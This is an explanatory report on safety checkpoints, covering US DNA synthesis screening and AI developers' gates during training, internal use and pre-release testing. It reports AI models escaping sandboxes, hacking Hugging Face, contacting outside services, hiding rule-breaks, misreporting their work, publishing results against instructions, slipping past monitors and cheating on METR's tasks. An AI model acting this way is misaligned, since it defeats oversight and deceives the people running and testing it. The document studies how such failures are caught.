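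Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software for suppliers a few years later. In April 2024 the US government made federal life-science funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and mostly vouched for their own compliance.

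A stricter policy replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and the suppliers. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

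The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory and could otherwise bypass the supplier's check. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. For machines already in use, the policy only encourages trade-ins and buybacks, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

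Screening remains voluntary for orders outside federal funding, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for such a law, signed by some of the DNA manufacturers it would bind and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have similar efforts. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep their American customers.

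The new policy gives the gate independent testing, a lasting record and real penalties, which it largely lacked before, but capacity may be its weak point. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but also wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests how incomplete coverage still is. There is little public evidence of harm from unscreened orders, and the case for the gate rests mainly on how much damage a single escape could do.

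ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, another 2026 policy, requires everyone involved in federally funded research, from scientist to funding agency, to review the research and attest that it is not in a prohibited category before funding or work can proceed. If a self-driving laboratory changes direction after that review, someone has to notice that the attestation no longer matches the research.

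The rules for cloud laboratories are less settled. The DNA policy governs purchases of genetic material and synthesizers, but it sets no general rules for the experiments a cloud laboratory runs for its customers. Apart from what ordinary laws on dangerous materials require, checks on those customers therefore appear to be largely up to the company. A cloud laboratory is well placed to make these checks because it knows who the customer is and can see the whole experiment, while a DNA supplier sees only an order.

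## AI models: checks during training and before internal use

An AI model can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it, because the developer may already be running thousands of copies in training, in testing or to write code for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safety gates for the period before release in 2026, in some cases after something had gone wrong.

### The case against waiting for release

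METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for earlier checks in January 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, pointed out that crash tests and clinical trials come before a product goes on sale because the product mainly endangers its users. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals its developer did not intend while working inside the company. A test shortly before release usually comes too late for these dangers, so METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest.

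METR added that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can stop its customers or staff from misusing a model by withdrawing their access, but somebody could still steal the model file, even if nobody is running it. By this reasoning, the decision to train a dangerous model needs a separate safety check.

An incident in July 2026 gave the argument much stronger support. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to test the full extent of its models' hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

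日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release, so a check at public release would never have covered it. An internal service that the models had misused failed on July 4, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with the wrong goals to do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in is evidence for his view, but it complicates the advice to test earlier, because the harm came from a safety test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, stronger isolation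 and monitoring all help, but he thinks none of them solves the problem of confining a system much smarter than the people who built the confinement.

The release gate still matters, and Hobbhahn's statement goes too far if it means otherwise. METR itself considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent many harms from outside users. Suppose a company's staff send a model a million requests a day, the public would send a billion, and one request in 10 million leads to a serious failure. Internal use would produce one failure every ten days, and public use would produce 100 a day. Some members of the public will also try to cause failures. But a single internal failure may do more damage, because the model can often reach source code and company systems that no customer can.

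### Permission to continue training

Before the break-in, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level in cybersecurity can, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time on September 1, 2026.

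The rule depends on someone measuring the ability while training is still changing it. On August 7, before it had a firm result, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It also required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met that standard.

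The framework does not forbid training above the threshold, but it requires OpenAI to reduce the risk "sufficiently" during development. The company's leaders decide what is sufficient after hearing from their Safety Advisory Group, so the standard is largely a matter of judgement even though the threshold is defined.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times that summer and autumn. Right after the break-in, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff examined each kind of job separately before letting it resume.

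On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a second pause, which lasted two weeks and this time affected reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The company says the security work caused great cost and delay, which suggests that the checkpoint held up work that would otherwise have gone ahead.

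OpenAI spent part of the time on monitoring, which had not previously covered all training and use involving tools. In the new system, detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity at every step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and need more computing power. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

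Under this rule, staff have to find a reason to let the work continue, whereas reviewers at most gates have to find a reason to stop it. Monitoring also runs alongside training without delaying it, so a manager in a hurry has less to gain by cutting it. However, it needs a lot of computing power, about 20% of what is used to run the models being monitored.

The system can miss problems that leave no recognizable trace. It relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work from Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives.

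A failure tested the new arrangements a month later, on September 20, when a research model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the response from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

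Detection was therefore quick, but halting the run was slow. The August rule probably applied to this run, in which case staff missed its deadline by about two hours. Little harm seems to have resulted. After some trial messages, the model sent the chatbot 18 questions, 14 about its task and four seeking wider access. Most of the replies OpenAI quoted were unhelpful. The same delay would matter far more if a model were attacking another company.

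OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It added two independent barriers and had people and models search for further ways out. It also abandoned training the model involved and decided to start a new run, although the training had already penalized the behaviour. The decision to discard a partly trained model suggests that OpenAI didn't trust further training to correct the fault.

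No outsider had to approve the restart. Zinner asks whether a company that has just lost control of an experiment should decide alone when to try again. He notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, welcomes outside auditors, but auditors can act as a checkpoint only if they see the evidence before the company resumes.

OpenAI has since dealt with the halting step. 日本時事新聞 describes a central system called Control Room that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop too, which is the safer default. But most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order, so the rule on who must give it, and when, matters more than how quickly Control Room acts.

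### Safety cases for training

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines on the documents a team should produce before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents are based on the safety case, a kind of argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries.

A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for an aircraft, because the aircraft's design stays fixed while the model changes throughout training. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Much of the safety case therefore has to be about the model's surroundings, which the developer controls better than the model itself.

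卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, lists evidence of three kinds:

- **On the training itself**, people and AI agents look for tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour.
- **On containment**, several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep trying to break them. The company stores records of what its AI agents do in a form nobody can alter.
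- **On monitoring**, the system must catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee can see the documents. The company is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it.

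These guidelines provide most of what a gate can. They require evidence and a lasting record, and because each veto is individual, the head of safety can stop a run even if everyone else wants it to go ahead. They provide less independence, since whoever writes the dissent and everyone with a veto work for the same company. The senior leader in charge of the run is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews, which is a reason to take it seriously but perhaps also to play down a problem. The guidelines are also recent, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

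After the September failure, investigators could test each assumption in OpenAI's safety case against what had happened, because the assumptions were written down. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second was only partly true, because a later search of the records found other contacts with the internet that the monitor had treated as less serious than they were. The next step, stopping the run after an alert, also failed. The published summary included no assumption about that step, though the full internal document may have covered it.

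### From research to the company's own staff

In November 2026 OpenAI arranged its safety checkpoints into three successive stages. Before entering the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Checks before the next stage |
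|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning, and replays of past coding work |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | The model's own behaviour, software that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |
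| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | The same protections, plus investigations of suspicious users | None, since this is the last stage |

As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent a model from causing harm, so it relies on isolation during research. That isolation has to end when staff start using the model for real work. Moving from research to internal use therefore raises the risk considerably, even though no customer notices the change. The law covers this move only in part, and OpenAI's own legal framework applies to internal use only in some cases.

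The scheme specifies where the internal-use gate falls and lists its tests. Most of the tests are quick, however, and the list doesn't include a minimum period of limited use before all staff get access. Anthropic's experience earlier in the year suggests why such a period might matter.

### Anthropic's 24-hour test

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic released it only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a checkpoint the company introduced in February, before its staff could use the model widely.

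Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as tests during training showed that a snapshot was ready. Staff could then use the snapshot in coding tools that let a model take many actions without asking permission each time. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about what it might do to internal systems. For 24 hours, the company therefore kept the first usable version out of those tools and restricted it to a small group of testers.

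Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen tests in parallel. The main ones were:

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An automated audit of the model's behaviour in many simulated situations | Deception, help with misuse and other unwanted behaviour |
| A version of the model with its awareness of being tested suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on recognizing a test |
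| Tasks that involve getting around safeguards | Whether it could act without a monitor noticing |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | Dangerous abilities that it was hiding |
| Problems to solve without written reasoning | How much it could plan without leaving a readable trace |
| A replay of a week of real requests from internal coding work | Unwanted actions in everyday use |
| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Cheating and other early signs |
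| Pressure from security specialists to steal the model file or secret keys | Willingness to help with the worst kinds of theft |

The suppressed version addressed the problem that good results may partly reflect the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its later tests, Anthropic found signs that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

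The tests found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and it refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out. The team combined these results into one recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block, and internal use began on February 24.

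The most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff began using the model. Early versions published internal technical material that a user had wanted kept private, and shut down other people's test runs along with the one a researcher had asked them to end. In rare cases they broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It adjusted the training in response and did not see the same severe behaviour in the final version. The company admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

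Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour test missed this. The behaviour tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which the company's automated auditor could not imitate convincingly. Many of the failures were rare. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model, but giving more people access would have defeated the purpose of holding it back. The short window also encouraged the team to focus on blatant faults.

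More capable models make the problem harder, because people trust them with more. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, but still thought it probably posed the greatest risk from unwanted behaviour. Staff gave it wider access and watched it less closely than earlier models. Testing the model alone can't measure this risk, because it also depends on how people will use the model.

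The training records already contained some of the evidence. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01%. In 300,000 transcripts, that would be about 150 attempts and 30 successes, which is enough to notice. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training before internal use began, but was unsure how it would carry over to real work. For this fault, more trials might have helped less than a better understanding of the existing ones.

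Anthropic still thought the test worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that technical problems would not use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. These changes would help the team make better use of the 24 hours without extending them.

### How many trials the rare failures needed

Anthropic published rates for several kinds of misbehaviour during internal use, as shares of the model's completions (single responses). They show how large a test would have had to be. By the rule that a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once takes about 3/p trials, the numbers are:

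| Behaviour | Share of completions | Trials needed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Clearly dishonest actions | Under 0.0002% | 1.5 million |
| Unauthorized transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

Anthropic gives these rates only as upper bounds. If the true rate of dishonest actions were a tenth of the published limit, the test would have needed 15 million trials. The rates also come from an automated monitor, which may have missed some cases. They reflect Anthropic's own mix of work, so another company's staff might trigger the same fault more or less often.

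A large developer probably has enough computing power to produce 1.5 million short completions in 24 hours, which is about 17 a second. But the worst behaviour occurred in long sessions, and a 30-hour session cannot finish within a 24-hour test.

The formula is also valid only if completions are independent, and they aren't. A model that meets an obstacle may make ten attempts to get around it in one session and none in the next thousand sessions. Suppose each session has 100 completions, and one session in 1,000 has the fault, with ten bad completions. The overall rate is 0.01%, so the formula gives a sample size of 30,000 completions. Those would come from 300 sessions, and the chance that at least one of them contains the fault is 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 sessions, or 300,000 completions.

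The same clustering can help testers who know what triggers the fault. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when a technical failure blocked its work. If all such attempts happened in the 1% of completions where something was blocked, the rate among those completions would be 1%, and testers could find the fault in about 300 trials under those conditions. Before internal use began, however, nobody knew to test those conditions.

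### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first gave staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did. It misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to report results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model found a better method, then spent an hour working out how to escape its restricted environment and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

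OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it to set a series of new records. The leak was harmless because it revealed only a way to train a small model faster, but no rollback could undo it.

In another case, the model got past a security check by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI had designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time, so they were poorly suited to a model that could pursue a plan for days.

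OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, since forgetting them had contributed to the problem. It also added a monitor that looked at the whole course of a session and could pause it until the user had checked. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20, 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

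A replay is good evidence that the same failures won't easily recur, but weaker evidence about new ones. The replay set was small, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's report of several good weeks is about internal use of this model under the new monitoring, but the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month in a test with reduced safeguards.

Both companies learned more from watching their staff use a model than from the tests beforehand. They differed in how much of the company was exposed at that point. Anthropic went from a small group of testers to widespread internal use after one day. OpenAI kept access limited, much like a canary release, and was able to withdraw the model before most of its staff depended on it. Limited use is slower and may take longer to reveal a rare fault, but each failure is likely to do less harm. The comparison covers only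 two models, and each company is the main source on its own case.

### When AI models run the experiments

The contest entry was also AI research that an AI model carried out by itself. As this kind of work becomes more common, it removes a pause that no safety document mentions. A researcher who starts an experiment in the evening and reads the result the next morning has a night to think before starting another. An AI agent whose experiments take 20 minutes can finish 72 in a day. If its third experiment contains a mistake and a person checks the work only once a day, the next 69 may build on that mistake.

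The self-driving laboratory has the same problem, but an AI research agent is less confined. It works on computers that may be connected to the rest of the company, and it can change the software that runs its experiments. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during training include the large number of actions nobody reviews individually and the size of research projects, which can involve far larger groups of agents than customers use, such as the 10,000 that worked on a famous problem in mathematics.

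A safety check on each large training run would miss most of this activity. The small language model in the contest was harmless, and reviewing its training would have wasted time. The danger came from the frontier model doing the research. The check therefore has to cover what the research agent is allowed to do and access, however small its experiment. OpenAI's decision to monitor all internal use of frontier models with tools meets this need better than reviewing each experiment could.

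Faster research can also make an approved safety case out of date. If agents rewrite training tasks or change the systems around a model every day, an assumption that was true at the start of a run may be false by the end of the week. The plan to pause when a new problem appears helps only if somebody notices which assumption a change undermines. Someone would probably have noticed during a slower project, perhaps by chance, but in a faster one the company has to assign the task to somebody or automate it.

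AI agents can do part of this safety work. OpenAI uses them to find flawed training tasks and to try to break its own isolation, and they can repeat both after every change. Huang told Ezra Klein that about 80% of Nvidia works on verification and 10 to 20% on design, and that AI developers have roughly the reverse proportions. Zinner reports that Huang wants AI developers to use far more computing power for testing, even if developing a model then takes ten times as much. Huang sells the chips they would use, so he has a financial interest in this advice, but it is sound for faults that more trials can reveal. The faults in Mythos Preview came to light during weeks of ordinary work by many people. To find faults like these, a developer would also have to let time pass.

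## AI models: testing before public release

Tests before a public release usually have to be finished by a set date. The developer runs most of them, but outside organizations also test some models. System cards and testers' reports sometimes give enough dates to work out how long the outside testers had.

### What the tests cover and what outside testers need

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covered the usual range of pre-release checks. Staff checked whether the model refused harmful requests and whether attackers could take control of it through text it read while working. They also measured its abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. In one biology trial, the model still made errors serious enough to ruin the resulting lab protocols. Anthropic also looked for deception and sabotage, using automated audits, training data, and trial use by staff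 and some outside users.

Anthropic tested several model snapshots, including "helpful-only" ones that had not been trained to refuse. Different snapshots were best at different dangerous tasks, so to be cautious, Anthropic used the highest score any of them reached.

Outside testers need much the same things, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups under access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the shallowest kind, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Even then the tester needs a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it. With white-box access, the deepest kind, the tester can examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it, which sometimes uncovers abilities that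 questions alone had not revealed. Deeper access makes leaks more damaging, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage that risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms.

Testers can better decide where to look when they know what the training data contained, which tools the released model will have, and what the company's own tests found. They also need a computing budget, since rare faults take many trials to find. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

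METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, and a version without guardrails (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's unedited chain of thought, and OpenAI answered questions about its internal practices. This access was fairly generous by the standards of earlier years, but it fell short of white-box access.

### How long outside testers have had

The usual yardstick for testing time comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same length of time as often necessary for substantially new systems.

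miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows that developers and testers have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The last column converts each window to weekdays. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is an organization that tests models for biological risks.

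| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
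| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From September 22, a week before release | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |

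The median window is between five and six weekdays, a little over a quarter of the European figure of 20. GPT-5 came closest to that figure. METR received its first snapshot exactly four weeks before release, which would be 20 weekdays if the access lasted until release day, but whether it did is not public. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

The table covers only disclosed testing windows, which may not be typical. A company that gave a tester two months, or no time at all, might not have published that fact. Very little information is available for models from late 2026. METR lists a September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the access in detail but omits its duration.

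The windows also differ in which model versions testers received. METR tested an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, not the released model. For o3, OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers got both early snapshots and final candidates for release. Testers may not work for the whole time they have access. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included "at least 2–3 days" of attempts to break its safeguards. The table also omits the number of testers, which affects how much testing can be done in a week.

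In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. GPT-4's testers reportedly had six months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week.

The time outside testers get with a model before release appears to have fallen from months to weeks or days, but it did not shrink with every release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, while METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. METR then had two to three weeks with o3, so the shortest testing periods did not apply to everyone, and it later had three weeks with GPT-5.

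In the Financial Times story, a tester of GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. If that is right, even 20 business days would have been too short to find them.

There are also arguments against longer windows. Charnock and colleagues point out that long evaluations occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release. A model may also change so much over 20 business days that the version tested is no longer the one released. The last objection is fair, but a tester who learns how the model behaves from an early snapshot can check the final version much faster. METR started its work on GPT-5 from a first snapshot in this way.

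### Why a short window costs more than its length suggests

Testers spend much of an evaluation connecting the model to their software, repairing whatever breaks and adapting their tasks. If this preparation takes four days, shortening the evaluation from 20 days to five reduces the testing time from 16 days to one. A three-day evaluation would end before the preparation was finished.

Charnock and colleagues find that testers given three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests. They can still run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. This is adequate for a model much like the last one, but a new ability may need a test that nobody has written yet.

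Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. Apollo Research received a first snapshot of the model on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, for a release on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision at least left the gap visible, whereas running its old tests and publishing the scores would have looked like a completed check.

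Test scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A tester without time to build a better scaffold may therefore greatly underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do for users.

**Cheating.** METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

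| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on results OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. For a robust measurement, METR would have needed time to close the loopholes in the tasks and run them again. More days with the unchanged tasks would not have helped much.

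A test is **saturated** when models score so high that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. If a model solves every problem, testers learn that it can handle the hardest one, but not how much more it can do. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress, and in its own trials it had seen abilities that the tests did not capture.

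Tests of AI research ability were also becoming inconclusive. Anthropic's next danger level was a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 employees. None thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Expert opinion is reasonable evidence when tests can't settle the question, but employees are not independent of the developer, and an outside tester with a week can't easily repeat the survey.

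Mythos Preview showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in about 29% of its test transcripts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of records from ordinary test suites as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The model seemed to recognize tests from clues such as exam-style questions.

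That experiment shows what the model can detect when asked, which is more than it considers unprompted. In about 27% of tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of cases in ordinary use. The model may also notice a test without writing that down, so these figures don't measure all of its awareness.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies as well. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, because telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

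**Help from the model under test.** Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with bad intentions could in principle have altered the measurements. Anthropic considered this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals in the model. Some of that evidence presumably came from the same evaluations, so the argument is partly circular. Anthropic also warned that teams on compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The remedy is to use an older, better-known model for this work or have people check it, but both take time.

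### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for getting more information out of a short testing window. Staff take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and software strips out identifying details. The software then cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches them for new kinds. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

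OpenAI can check whether a forecast was wrong by applying the same measurements to real conversations after the release, which isn't possible with most safety tests. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total and tracking 20 categories, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use.

In its best-known result, the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). With only 13 cases, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. The cases cover only categories that OpenAI's test also measured and whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all the tracked categories, the method was right 84% of the time.

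The forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, which matter most for a release.

The simulation's largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error more to differences between the simulated and real environments than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that a perfectly realistic environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They also report that auditing the simulation would have revealed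 calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1, though they established this in retrospect and for only one, fairly common fault.

Replay largely solves the problem of test awareness in these conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. Because replay takes computing time rather than calendar time, a developer can also learn much more in a week by running more conversations.

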